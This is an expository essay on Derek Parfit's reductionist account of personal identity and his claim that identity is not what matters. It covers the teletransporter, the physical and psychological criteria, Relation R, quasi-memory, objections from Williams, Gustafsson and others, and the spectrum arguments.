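# Parfit's Reductionism and the Claim That Personal Identity Is Not What Matters

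## What was Parfit asking about personal identity?

The problem of personal identity is to say what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. A woman of seventy may differ from the girl in an old photograph in size, opinions and most of her cells, and still be the same person. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, argued that a person's continued existence consists only in certain physical and psychological continuities. He also argued that our reasons to care specially about our own futures come from the psychological continuities, whether or not these amount to identity. Parfit thought that most people believe otherwise about themselves, usually without noticing, and that correcting this belief should change their views about prudence and morality.

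### The teletransporter

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, introduced the subject with a story. A man is about to travel to Mars by Teletransporter for the first time. He is nervous, but his wife has made the trip often and there is nothing wrong with her. When he presses a button, he will lose consciousness, and a Scanner on Earth will destroy his brain and body while recording the exact states of all his cells. The record will travel by radio to Mars, where a Replicator will build a brain and body exactly like his out of new matter. He will wake about an hour later, though it will seem like only a moment. He presses the button and seems to wake at once in a different cubicle. He finds the cut from that morning's shave on his upper lip.

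Several years and many trips later, he presses the button and stays awake. He hears a whirring sound, then nothing. He tells the attendant that the machine is not working, and the attendant hands him a card explaining that the New Scanner records a traveller's blueprint without destroying the body. If he waits an hour, he can use the intercom to talk to himself on Mars. He protests that if he is here he can't also be on Mars. Then a man in a white coat takes him aside and tells him that the New Scanner has been damaging the hearts of the people it scans. He will be healthy on Mars, but on Earth he must expect his heart to fail within a few days.

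Parfit called the person who wakes on Mars the "Replica". As the story continues, the Replica tries to console the dying man over the intercom. He says that he loves the same woman and will help her care for the children, and that he will finish the dying man's book, since he has all the drafts and intentions. This helps the dying man a little.

Parfit named the earlier episode Simple Teletransportation. Some readers of science fiction regard it as the fastest way to travel. Others think the traveller dies when he presses the button, and somebody else, exactly like him, walks out on Mars. The machine is much harder to think of as transport in the later episode, which Parfit named the Branch-Line Case. The two men can talk to each other. When the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. The man on Mars will also feel nothing when the man on Earth has his heart attack, and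 will live for another forty years afterwards.

### Same in which sense?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "same". Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical with its earlier self, but it is still numerically the same ball. People mix the two senses when they say that a man is no longer the same person since his accident. They mean that he, the very same person, now has a different character. As Parfit pointed out in his 1995 essay *The Unimportance of Identity*, an "identity crisis" is likewise about what kind of person to be. Fear for one's own survival is about numerical identity. Someone may expect to be a different person after marrying, in the qualitative sense, but they will still have survived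 the change.

The traveller and his Replica are qualitatively identical. Readers of science fiction dispute whether they are also numerically identical. But the dying man on Earth can also ask whether he has reason to care about the next forty years of the man on the screen in the way he would care about his own. Most people would not think of this as a separate question. On what Parfit called the natural view, identity is what matters, so if the man on Mars is someone else, the man on Earth faces something nearly as bad as ordinary death. Parfit agreed that the Replica in this case is someone else, but held that being destroyed and replicated would be about as good as ordinary survival. His arguments all depend on distinguishing the two questions, and one can accept that distinction while rejecting his verdict.

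### The Physical and Psychological Criteria

To decide whether the Replica is the traveller, we need a criterion of personal identity. Some writers use this phrase to mean our way of finding out whether this is the person we met before, but Parfit meant what a person's identity over time necessarily consists in. Sauchelli, in *Personal identity*, an introduction to this part of Parfit's book, calls Parfit's kind of criterion metaphysical and the other kind epistemological. Fingerprints are good evidence that a suspect is the burglar, but being the burglar does not consist in having certain fingerprints. A criterion in Parfit's sense also leaves out things that usually accompany a person's survival but aren't necessary for it, such as keeping the same heart.

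For ordinary objects, the usual answer appeals to physical continuity. A red billiard ball today is the same ball as a white one last year only if an unbroken path through space and time connects them, there was a ball at every point on that path, and the ball's existence at each point helped cause its existence at the next. The object need not keep the same matter. If shipwrights replace all of a ship's planks one at a time over fifty years, it is still the same ship, though it contains none of the original wood.

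Applied to people, this idea needs an adjustment, because people survive the loss of much of their bodies. What seems indispensable is the brain. On the **Physical Criterion**, in Parfit's preferred version, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if two conditions hold:

- enough of the earlier person's brain still exists to be the brain of a living person, and it is now the later person's brain;
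- this physical continuity has not branched, meaning that it does not run from the one earlier person to two or more later people.

Believers in the criterion add that identity just consists in these facts. On this view, the Replica in Simple Teletransportation is not the traveller, who has died. Parfit found an older form of this idea among Christians who insist on burial. They fear that if their ashes were scattered, even God could only make a Replica of them, not bring them back. Other Christians believe that God could reassemble the original bits of matter, much as a watchmaker reassembles a dismantled watch.

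On the **Psychological Criterion**, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, this continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. Psychological continuity consists, roughly, of overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Parfit distinguished three versions by what counts as the right cause. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of enough of the brain, so the Replica is again not the traveller. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest version allows any cause. On both, the Replica in Simple Teletransportation is the traveller, so the machine is a means of transport. Sauchelli records that Parfit supported the Wide version in 1984, withdrew his support in a note the following year, and in the 1987 edition told readers they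 need not choose between the three.

The clause about branching matters in the case of the man with the failing heart. Two people cannot both be numerically identical with one earlier person, since they would then be identical with each other. Under the Physical Criterion and the Narrow Psychological Criterion, the traveller is the man on Earth, because only he has the old brain. Under the wider versions, the man on Earth and the man on Mars are both psychologically continuous with the man before the scan, each by a reliable route. The clause, taken literally, then makes the original traveller identical with neither. Yet Parfit thought it clear that in this case the traveller remains on Earth. Anyone who wants a Wide criterion as a finished theory of identity has to address this conflict. It mattered less to Parfit, because he did not think that anything important depends on which criterion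 we adopt.

Parfit warned against assuming that materialists, who believe that there are no purely mental things or events, will favour the Physical Criterion. Someone can reject that criterion without believing in a soul, because they can think that every mental event is an event in a brain and that a person could still continue in a new brain, provided that psychological continuity holds.

### Reductionism, nations and clubs

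Parfit put these criteria on the same side of a deeper division, despite their differences. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) asked whether being the same person consists wholly in other facts or is a further fact. Reductionists think that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about brains, bodies, and physical and mental events. They may also claim, as Parfit did, that we can describe all these facts impersonally, without presupposing that the same person is present throughout or even asserting that the experiences belong to a person.

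Non-reductionists think that personal identity involves something beyond physical and psychological continuity. On the best-known version of their view, each of us is a Cartesian Ego (after Descartes), a purely mental thing that exists separately from the brain, the body and experiences, and whose continued existence is all-or-nothing. A separately existing self could also be a physical entity that physicists have yet to recognise. Supporters of a more modest position, which Parfit named the Further Fact View, do not believe in separately existing selves but still hold that personal identity is a fact beyond these continuities. Parfit thought this position indefensible, and asked what the further fact could consist in if there is no separate self.

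To make reductionism seem less strange, Parfit borrowed a comparison from David Hume, who had likened the soul to a republic. France exists, unlike the fictional Ruritania, but its existence just involves the existence of its citizens, living together in certain ways on its territory. Nobody supposes that France is an extra thing that might vanish while every citizen and field stayed as before. It does not follow that France is the same thing as its citizens and land. Similarly, Parfit held that a person has a body and thoughts and is distinct from both, but does not exist separately from them.

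In the 1995 essay, Parfit named this Constitutive Reductionism and compared it to the relation between a statue and its bronze. Melting the statue destroys it but leaves the lump of bronze, so the two cannot be the same thing, even though the statue just consists in the bronze. He thought it too simple to say that persons just are their bodies. He also declined to say, as some Buddhist texts do, that there are no persons. He agreed that there had never been any witches, only persecuted women, but held that nations and persons do exist.

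Parfit's comparison with clubs shows what reductionism implies. A club meets for several years and then stops. Later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club, or started a new one just like it? Suppose neither the old rules nor any law settles this, and the members themselves would not give an answer. Then the question has no answer, even though we know everything that happened once we know who met, when, and under what rules. Parfit called such a question *empty*, meaning that its possible answers describe the same outcome. We could decide to call it the old club, but that would settle how we talk without telling us anything more about what happened.

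If reductionism is true of persons, "Am I about to die?" could sometimes be an empty question. Few people find this easy to believe. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains well why we accept empty questions about clubs but not about ourselves. If I think some future person will be me, I expect to have that person's experiences, and it seems that either I will have them or I won't. Chappell traces this to a picture of the mind as a container. We can imagine losing all our memories and turning into a cat, and we can imagine a cat replacing us. The later thoughts and sensations might be exactly the same in both cases, yet we seem to be imagining two different things, apparently because only in the first does the cat's mental life go on in the container that used to be ours.

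If a Cartesian Ego's identity did not depend on its thoughts and experiences, nobody could keep track of it. Locke and Kant had both noticed that a series of souls might pass memories and character from one to the next. Parfit used this point, together with the Branch-Line Case, to argue against the idea that we are directly aware of a persisting self. Just before pressing the button, the traveller thinks "Snow is falling". The Replica becomes conscious on Mars, seems to remember having just had that thought, and thinks "So it must be cold". He wrongly believes that one thinker had both thoughts, but from the inside his state is exactly like that of someone who did have both. So when we follow our own thoughts, we are aware only of psychological continuity. Parfit concluded that without some other reason to believe in Cartesian Egos, we should no more believe in them than in water-nymphs,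 though he did not conclude that talk of them is meaningless.

Parfit thought there could have been evidence for non-reductionism. In his example, a Japanese woman seems to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, and she tells archaeologists where the warrior buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons. They find it there, in ground undisturbed for 2,000 years. If most people alive could produce such evidence, with no physical link to the dead, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memory from life to life. Further evidence might then have suggested that this carrier exists either completely or not at all. We have no such evidence, and we have a good deal of evidence that memory depends on the brain, so Parfit concluded that non-reductionism is false, although it could have been true.

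Chappell thinks Parfit conceded too much here. Finding souls that transmit memories would reveal a second carrier of psychological continuity, and a reductionist could still say that being Napoleon reincarnated consists in that continuity, whatever carries it. This seems right about the memories. Parfit's imagined evidence that the carrier is all-or-nothing is harder for a reductionist to accommodate, because it would at least rule out the intermediate cases Parfit used to argue that our identity can be indeterminate.

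### From Locke to Parfit

Parfit inherited the problem from John Locke, who at the end of the seventeenth century proposed that a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past experiences. Critics soon objected that memory presupposes identity and so cannot explain it. In the 1950s the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man alive today who is psychologically continuous with Guy Fawkes, the Gunpowder plotter. If this continuity makes him Fawkes, it should also make a second man in the same condition Fawkes, but they cannot both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that identity requires the same body.

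In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) answered that psychological continuity can still provide a criterion of identity if we add that it must not branch. If it did branch, he argued, we should stop speaking of identity and give each branch the importance we used to give identity. He drew on Sydney Shoemaker's work on memory and David Wiggins's case of a person who divides in two. He set out to challenge the beliefs that questions about our identity must always have answers and that important matters such as survival and responsibility depend on those answers.

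The paper made an immediate impression. A Gifford lecturer, in *Identity and Continuity of Experience*, said it had set off a spate of lively discussions and quoted Terence Penelhum's judgment that it had "largely transformed the discussion of self-identity". Parfit gave the argument its full form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), then restated and defended it in the essay of 1995. In "We Are Not Human Beings" (2012), he returned to the question of what we are and claimed that each of us is the part of a human being that does the thinking. A reply, *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* (2015), argues that this claim is inconsistent with any account of identity as psychological continuity, including Parfit's own.

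### Can science fiction teach us anything here?

Some philosophers would have objected to the story of the green button. The American logician W. V. Quine granted that science fiction has its uses in philosophy, but doubted that we can ask what sameness of person would require in circumstances nobody has met, because he thought the question supposes that words have a logical force beyond what our past needs gave them. Parfit quoted the remark and guessed that Wittgenstein would have agreed. On this view, our concept of a person depends on ordinary facts, such as the fact that bodies don't come in duplicate. When a story removes those facts, we have no basis for applying the concept, so whatever we say about the Replica is an invention.

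Parfit replied that the criticism would be fair if we had no reaction to the stories. But most people who imagine themselves in the cubicle find that they have strong beliefs about what would happen, and these beliefs are about themselves, not about the word "person". In 1995 Parfit accepted the point about scaffolding, saying that the cases are there to reveal "not what the truth is, but what we believe". For that purpose it hardly matters whether anyone could build the machine. He distinguished cases that break the laws of nature from those that are only technically impossible, and observed that even the first kind can be useful, as when Einstein asked what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light.

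This seems a sufficient defence of using the teletransporter to find out what people assume, but it is less clear that it covers everything Parfit did with such cases. To show that the assumptions are false, he appealed partly to facts about how the mind depends on the brain, which do not depend on science fiction. But he also appealed to judgments about further imaginary cases, such as the judgment that replacing a few more cells could not make all the difference between life and death. A follower of Quine may reasonably ask why those judgments deserve more trust than the ones Parfit wanted us to give up. Parfit acknowledged that his own reactions did not fully match his view. He wrote that when he was about to press the button, he might still be tempted to pay the larger fare and go by spaceship, just as someone at a high window can feel afraid while knowing that there is no danger.

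Parfit thought that fear was irrational, and he needed two claims to show it. The first is that reductionism is true, so there is no further fact for the machine to leave behind on Earth. The second is that identity is not what matters. On this claim, a person's reason for special concern about someone in the future comes from Relation R (psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause), which can hold without identity. Parfit knew of philosophers who accepted the first claim but resisted the second, and he believed that their position could not be defended.

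## What is Relation R?

Relation R combines psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. The distinction matters because only continuity could be what identity consists in, while much of what people want from their futures is connectedness.

### Connectedness and continuity

Locke's view, taken literally, makes it impossible for anyone to forget what they have done. Parfit observed that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he was certainly the person who had done so. He revised Locke's idea in two ways. Besides memory, he counted the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the link that holds when a belief, desire or character trait persists. He also let the links form chains, so someone who has forgotten a day can still be linked to it through the days in between.

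**Psychological connectedness** consists of direct connections of these kinds. It comes in degrees. Someone today might have several thousand direct connections to someone yesterday, or only one, which would be too few to make them the same person. Parfit did not think that anyone could plausibly define precisely how many are enough, but he claimed that there are enough if the number of direct connections, over any day, is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. He called this **strong connectedness**. **Psychological continuity** consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

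An example with invented figures shows how psychological continuity can hold without strong connectedness. Suppose that nearly everyone has 1,000 direct connections over each day, so that strong connectedness requires 500, and that each decade a certain woman loses 30 per cent of her remaining connections to any given day in her past.

| Time between two dates in her life | Direct connections | Strongly connected? | Continuous? |
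|---|---|---|---|
| One day | about 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 years | 700 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 years | 490 | No | Yes |
| 50 years | 168 | No | Yes |

At seventy she is strongly connected to herself at sixty, and at sixty she was strongly connected to herself at fifty. But at seventy she is not strongly connected to herself at fifty, because only 490 connections remain. So strong connectedness is not *transitive*, because it can hold between a first thing and a second, and between the second and a third, without holding between the first and the third. Identity, however, is transitive, so if Bertie was Russell, and Russell was the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie was that author. If identity consisted in strong connectedness, the woman of seventy would be the woman of sixty, who would be the woman of fifty, but the woman of seventy would not be the woman of fifty.

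Continuity avoids this contradiction because a chain from age seventy back to sixty and a chain from sixty back to fifty form one longer chain, even if the woman had no direct connections left to her youth. Parfit (1973) compared continuity to being "related to" someone, which is equally true of all our relatives, and connectedness to being closely related, which is a matter of degree.

In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson repeats Anthony Brueckner's complaint that it is hard to see why the figure of one half should be special. Gustafsson adds that a threshold may suit an account of identity, which is all-or-nothing, but is less suited to an account of what matters, which should allow for degrees. It is also unclear how to count connections that many people share. Knowing how to swim connects a woman to her past, but millions of other people can swim too. Parfit suggested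 giving more weight to distinctive connections, meaning those that differ between different people. Gustafsson objects that this is circular, because we would need to know which people are different before we could apply the criterion. Parfit could perhaps reply that we need only tell people apart at a single time, which doesn't require a criterion of identity *over* time.

### The full criterion and its three versions

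The definition of continuity makes the Psychological Criterion more exact. X today is the same person as Y in the past if and only if overlapping chains of strong connectedness link them, these chains have the right kind of cause, and they have not branched. In the first printing of Parfit's book, the last condition was instead that no different person is also continuous with Y.

The three versions of the criterion differ only over the cause. The **Narrow** version requires the normal cause, as we ordinarily do for memory. Parfit imagined that he is knocked unconscious in a climbing accident, and that his companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards Parfit seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember their last few experiences before being knocked out, so his apparent memory comes from the companion's story and is not a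 real memory. The Narrow version also allows for continuity of character when someone's character changes radically as they grow older, but not when a surgeon produces an unwanted change by tampering with their brain. Since the normal cause includes the survival of the brain, this version usually agrees with the Physical Criterion. It is more demanding because the same brain could survive without enough psychological continuity.

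The **Wide** version (any reliable cause) and the **Widest** (any cause) use words like "memory" more broadly, to cover links with unusual causes. On all three versions, a person might survive complete amnesia if enough of their character, beliefs and desires remained. Locke denied this. Parfit wrote in 1984 that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

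Parfit used an analogy with artificial eyes to show why the choice of version might not matter much. Suppose a blind man receives a plastic lens and a tiny computer that sends the right signals along his optic nerve. His visual experiences now match what is in front of him and depend on it reliably. If seeing requires the normal cause, he does not see, but what he has is just as good. Parfit thought that psychological continuity with an abnormal cause might likewise fail to be identity and still be just as good. He therefore allowed any cause in his account of what matters, and defended this claim mainly with cases of replication.

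### Identity as R plus uniqueness

Parfit summed up the relation between Relation R and personal identity in a formula:

**PI = R + U**

Personal identity (PI) consists of R plus U, the fact that R holds uniquely, between one present person and only one future person. R contributes everything psychological, such as memories, plans and traits. U is needed because one person cannot be two people. Whether U holds may depend on something that happens elsewhere. If a machine in another city makes a second person who is also continuous with the traveller, U fails, even though the traveller's relation to the first person has not changed. Parfit used the case of a person who divides to argue that nearly all of the value of identity comes from R rather than U.

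The formula works as an account of identity only if we read R as continuity. Gustafsson points out that R, as Parfit officially defined it, is not transitive because of the "and/or" in the definition. Suppose Ann is continuous with Beth, and Beth has a single memory copied from Carl. R holds at each step, however weakly, but Ann may have lost that memory and have no tie to Carl.

In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (1999), Parfit said that he would no longer defend a purely psychological criterion of identity, and that it is acceptable to regard ourselves as essentially human beings, who exist before they become persons. He thought disagreements about the criterion of identity were less important if identity is not what matters.

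### Does memory presuppose identity?

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, called Locke's account of identity a "wonderful mistake". He thought it self-evident that consciousness of personal identity presupposes identity and so cannot constitute it. This can be read as a point about the word "remember". A man can remember only his own experiences. If a friend describes a storm so vividly that the man seems to recall it, he still doesn't remember it. So to establish that he remembers an experience, we must already have established that he is the person who had it. An account that explains identity by memory would then be circular, as would any account that appeals to Relation R.

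Parfit answered with a wider concept that Sydney Shoemaker had introduced, *quasi-memory*. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if three things are true:

- they seem to remember having an experience;
- someone did have this experience;
- their apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

The second condition uses the word "someone", which removes the circularity. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of our own experiences. As Roache (2006) puts it in *A defence of quasi-memory*, a person who quasi-remembers doing something can infer only that somebody did it, and whether they did it themselves is a further question.

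To show that we could have quasi-memories of other people's lives, Parfit imagined that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory-traces into Jane's brain. When Jane wakes, she seems to remember looking across water at a white church. She has never been to Italy, but she recognizes the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice, where Paul often goes. She also seems to remember lightning that forked and struck both the church's bell-tower and the red funnel of a passing tug. Paul remembers this too, and has kept a newspaper report of it. Parfit concluded that Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion, since she can learn from it how the lightning looked to Paul.

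Parfit allowed that Jane's memory may present the scene as something she herself saw, but said that she need not believe it. If she seemed to remember shaving "her" beard while seeing Paul's face in the mirror, she would know at once whose experience it was. With other apparent memories, such as hearing a tune, she might be unable to tell. A few copied memories do not make Jane the same person as Paul, because the criterion requires overlapping chains of very many connections, which Parfit compared to the strands of a rope.

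He treated intentions in the same way. Perhaps we can intend only our own actions, but someone about to divide into two people could *quasi-intend* that one of them roam the world and the other stay at home. Both would inherit these quasi-intentions and, unless they changed their minds, carry them out.

### Do copied memories keep their content?

The case of Jane assumes that we can separate what a memory is about from the sense that it is one's own. In 1990 the philosopher Marya Schechtman wrote that this "mineness" cannot be separated from a memory's content. Thomas Reid, Butler's ally against Locke, had gone further. He thought it contradictory for someone to remember an event without being convinced that they existed at the time.

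Some clinical evidence counts against both. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient, R.B., who had suffered a head injury. He could recall particular incidents from his life, with their times and places, and knew that they concerned him, but he did not feel that the memories belonged to him. In his words, they lacked "ownership". Klein and Nichols conclude that one component of the mind delivers the content of a memory and another generates the sense that the memory is one's own. R.B. is only one patient, and his memories were of his own life. Still, if the description is right, the sense of ownership is not part of every memory of a particular incident, and Jane's memories could lack it too.

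R.B.'s case does not settle another of Schechtman's worries, about the content of memories. She holds that what a memory contains depends partly on its place among the rest of a person's beliefs, feelings and associations, so some content must be lost when surgeons move the memory into another person's mind. For example, the white church may remind Paul of his honeymoon but have no such association for Jane. Sven Bernecker, replying to Schechtman in *Further thoughts on memory*, rejects this holism and defends quasi-memory as a kind of memory that leaves open whose experience is remembered.

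Even if Schechtman is right, it isn't clear how much this damages Parfit's view. Jane could lack Paul's associations and still learn how the lightning looked. And when a machine copies a whole brain, as in teletransportation, it also copies the beliefs and feelings that surround each memory. The holist can reply that these include the person's understanding of whose life it is. But the Replica has that understanding too, and if he is someone else, it is mistaken. So the worry seems most serious for small transplants, and Parfit's criterion does not depend on those.

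### Can we describe a life without mentioning whose it is?

In 1984 Parfit also held, more boldly, that we could describe all our experiences, and the links between them, without saying that anyone has them. He took the idea from Georg Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century scientist and aphorist, who thought that Descartes should have said "It thinks" instead of "I think", just as we say "It thunders" when there is no thing that does the thundering.

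Bernard Williams objected that this leaves us unable to tell thoughts in one life from thoughts in another. If every report begins "It is thought", we need to say *where* it is thought, and the natural way to do this is to name a thinker. Parfit replied that we could instead say that the thought occurs in the life that now depends directly on a certain body, and then explain the unity of that life by quasi-memory and the other links.

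P. F. Strawson and Shoemaker offered a harder argument, rooted in Kant. To know about an objective world, a thinker must rely on memories of past observations. These memories are useful only if the thinker can work out when and where the observations took place. That would be too difficult if the memories could come from any point of view. The simplest restriction is that they all come from a single path through space and time, such as the path of one brain. But then the thinker can ascribe all of them to one observer. The philosopher Quassim Cassam concluded that anyone who knows about the world must be aware of their own identity through time.

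Parfit put off his answer to this Kantian argument in *Reasons and Persons* and gave it in 1999. He imagined beings who are like us except that they have no concept of a person. They have the concept of a body, and of a sequence of thoughts, experiences and acts tied to one body, and they name these sequences. Where we say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they say that in Tenzing there was a climbing of Everest. One who had seen a fire would say, "This included a seeing of the fire." Parfit argued that such beings could know about the world as well as we do. They need to know that their remembered observations all occurred in the sequence tied to one body, but they don't need to think that an observer made them. The Kantian argument shows at most that they *could* ascribe the observations to themselves.

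Cassam pointed out that the content of a thought such as "I am tired" depends on whom it is about, so a complete description of the thought must mention that person. Parfit accepted that this refuted his earlier claim that we could fully describe reality without saying that people exist. He did not think it refuted reductionism, because we can't fully describe the thought "That is my audio system" without mentioning the audio system either, and nobody concludes that an audio system is something more than its working parts. He kept the weaker claim that his imagined beings' way of thinking is no worse than ours.

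Shoemaker, also a reductionist, thought that Parfit treated experiences too much like bricks, which can exist without being part of any building. Shoemaker held that an experience must have a subject. Parfit replied that this dependence is compatible with reductionism. A move in chess cannot occur outside a game, and could not have been a move in a different game, yet the game consists of its moves. Similarly, experiences might require a person even though the person's existence partly consists in those experiences.

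This seems right as far as it goes, though Parfit's imagined beings are least convincing when they act. They must regard their own decisions as events that happen, and he admitted that it is hard to think this way while deciding. But the answer to Butler doesn't depend on these beings, because it requires only that we can describe the links between two experiences without assuming that the *same* person had both. Quasi-memory allows this even if every experience must have some subject.

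### Why continuity is not enough

When Parfit introduced the two relations, he wrote that connectedness is more important than continuity "both in theory and in practice". Later in the book he was more cautious, saying that he knew of no argument that either relation matters more and assuming that neither does. He did argue against the view that *only* continuity matters.

His first reason concerns memory. Suppose you learn that in two days you will remember only tomorrow's experiences. There will still be continuity of memory, because each day will be linked to the next. Yet most people would deeply regret losing all their direct memories of their lives up to now. A man's desires could also change completely with no break in continuity, if he gradually stopped loving everyone he now loves and replaced all his present aims. Most of us would not want our lives to be so episodic, and we also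 value and want to keep parts of our characters.

Parfit extended the point by imagining people who live forever in slowly changing bodies. Their distinctive memories and traits last for about 500 years, so everyone is continuous with themselves in the remote past but connected only to themselves in the last few centuries. If one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", nobody can assume that the speaker remembers it or has anything in common with the explorer. Only continuity joins the two, and it is hard to see why that alone should mean much to either. Ordinary lives are too short for connectedness to disappear so completely, but it still weakens, and Parfit used this to argue that a person may rationally care less about their own distant future.

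### Gustafsson's dilemma about the order of time

Gustafsson argues that no purely psychological form of continuity can be what matters, whether or not its psychological links must follow the order of time. He calls an account purely psychological if it does not require these links to run through the spatio-temporal continuity of a brain. He argues against the claim that a future person's psychological continuity with your present self is both necessary and sufficient to justify your special concern for them.

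Suppose first that the chain of links must run entirely forwards or entirely backwards. Gustafsson adapts an example of Reid's. A boy is flogged. As a young officer, he captures a flag and remembers the flogging. As an old general, he still remembers the flogging but has forgotten the capture and everything since. If we count only memories, both the officer and the general are linked to the boy, but no forward chain leads from the officer to the general. So the officer would have no reason for special concern about his own old age. Parfit described a similar case, in which someone takes a sleeping pill that will erase their memory of the last half-hour before sleep. If concern required a forward chain of memories, it should be no worse for them to learn during that half-hour that the pill was a fatal poison.

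Suppose instead that the chain may go back in time and then forward again. The officer is now linked to the general through the boy. But suppose surgeons divide a man's brain and place each half in a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. Gustafsson calls them Lefty and Righty. A chain runs from Lefty back to the original man, and then forward to Righty in old age, or Old Righty. If such chains count, Lefty should have special concern for Old Righty, as if Righty's old age were his own, and this seems wrong. Yet Lefty and Old Righty are linked at least as well as the officer and the general. Parfit wanted to exclude such chains, and wrote that continuity is transitive in either direction of time, but not if we combine the two directions.

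A ban on branching would exclude Lefty's concern for Old Righty, but Gustafsson thinks such a ban is arbitrary in an account of what matters, which, unlike identity, need not be a one-to-one relation. We also cannot say that the chain between Lefty and Old Righty has the wrong kind of cause. It consists of the original man's links to each of them, and both links must have the right kind of cause because he seems to have reason for concern about both.

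The most natural reply is that Parfit also counts psychological connections other than memory. The officer and the general share many beliefs, desires and traits, as do the man who takes the pill and the man who wakes up. This restores a forward chain in both cases. But Lefty and Old Righty share many beliefs too, so if sharing is enough, they are directly connected. We could instead require that the later belief depend causally on the earlier one. Against this, Gustafsson imagines that Lefty publishes a philosophy paper that brings Old Righty to share many of Lefty's most fundamental beliefs. Enough influence of this trivial kind would give Lefty special concern for one of his readers. Gustafsson concludes that we must require something like the normal cause, a continuing brain, and that it is then no longer clear that teletransportation preserves what matters.

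Parfit could answer that a paper passes on some beliefs and no memories, which falls far short of strong connectedness. If far more of Lefty's mind passed to Old Righty, the case would resemble partial replication, and it would be less absurd for Lefty to care. But this answer relies on the threshold of one half, which has little independent support. It also requires the later states to depend on the earlier ones, and Jeff McMahan told Gustafsson that Parfit preferred not to require even that. Parfit would do better to require this dependence and to look for a difference, other than keeping the same brain, between preserving a mind and merely influencing one. Parfit's phrase "any cause" does not supply such a difference, though Gustafsson's argument does not rule it out.

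## What do the three spectra of gradual replacement show?

According to the Psychological Criterion, a person ceases to exist when their psychological continuity, including their memories and character, ends completely, even if the same brain still supports consciousness. Bernard Williams argued that we do not really believe this, because when we imagine losing that continuity and then being hurt, we still expect to feel the pain ourselves.

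### The prisoner and the neurosurgeon

In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) imagined a captor who says he will torture Williams tomorrow, then lists the changes he will first make to Williams's mind. In Parfit's simpler version, a callous neurosurgeon will operate on a prisoner's brain while the prisoner is conscious and in pain. During the operation, the surgeon will flip three switches. The first will remove all the prisoner's memories of his life before the pain began. The second will make him believe that he is Napoleon and give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, such as reviewing the Imperial Guard. The third will give him Napoleon's character.

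The prisoner has no obvious reason to expect that any of these switches will end the pain for him. The first removes his memories, but he may be in too much agony to notice. The second changes only his dispositions, so that if the pain stopped and someone asked who he was, he would answer "Napoleon". The third gives him Napoleon's character, which might bring slight relief if Napoleon had more fortitude. So he seems to have reason to dread all of the pain, even though by the end the sufferer will have none of his memories or character. If the sufferer is still the prisoner, identity cannot consist in psychological continuity. The Physical Criterion then looks correct, because the same brain continues throughout.

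A defender of the Psychological Criterion could answer that short-term memories link each moment of the pain to the next. Parfit blocked this answer by adding a moment of unconsciousness after the prisoner has lost his other memories. The defender could also object that the story begs the question, because saying that *he* fails to notice the loss assumes that he is still there. Williams would reply that this is overwhelmingly the natural assumption. It is hard to believe that a man could cease to exist halfway through his agony because he had lost his memories.

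There is some reason to distrust this reaction. Williams noticed that when we imagine the same kind of case from outside, with two other people exchanging memories and characters, it is natural to say that they have swapped bodies. Ninan (2021) reports his point in *Williams on the Self and the Future*: imagining the case from the first-person point of view supports bodily continuity, and imagining it from the third-person supports psychological continuity. Both verdicts can't be right, so the prisoner's dread is better evidence of what we believe about ourselves than of what is true. Parfit replaced Williams's single case with a long range of cases, each very like its neighbours.

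### From a few switches to Napoleon

In the **Psychological Spectrum**, a surgeon has many switches, each of which slightly changes a patient's psychology. Each case in the spectrum is an alternative operation in which he flips a different number of switches. In the mildest, he flips one or two, and the patient loses a few memories, gains a few that fit Napoleon's life, becomes more bad-tempered and is no longer upset by seeing people killed. In the most extreme, he flips them all, and the person who wakes has no psychological connection to the patient.

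Parfit considered three views about which of these operations the patient would survive:

- *No answer*: he survives the mild operations and not the most extreme, but for many in between it is neither true nor false that he survives.
- *Hidden border*: there are two neighbouring operations such that he survives one and dies in the other, though nobody could find out where they are.
- *Survival throughout*: he survives all of them.

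A hidden border is hard to accept, because losing one or two more memories would then end a life. But the view that there is no answer to whether the patient survives seems worse from his position. He knows that someone will wake in agony, and it seems to him that either he will feel it or he won't. If the person who wakes will be fully conscious of the pain, that person can't be partly him. Survival throughout therefore looks like the best choice, which supports Williams's conclusion that having the same working brain is enough for survival.

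### Replacing cells with duplicates

In the **Physical Spectrum**, the patient's psychology stays the same while surgeons replace some proportion of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates, all in one operation. The proportion is 1 per cent in a case near one end, 50 per cent in the middle and 99 per cent near the far end. At 100 per cent, they destroy his whole brain and body and later build a Replica, as in teletransportation. Parfit wrote in 1984 that the mildest cases were already technically possible, because scientists had transplanted brain tissue from one mammal to another, and the recipient's brain seemed not to reject it.

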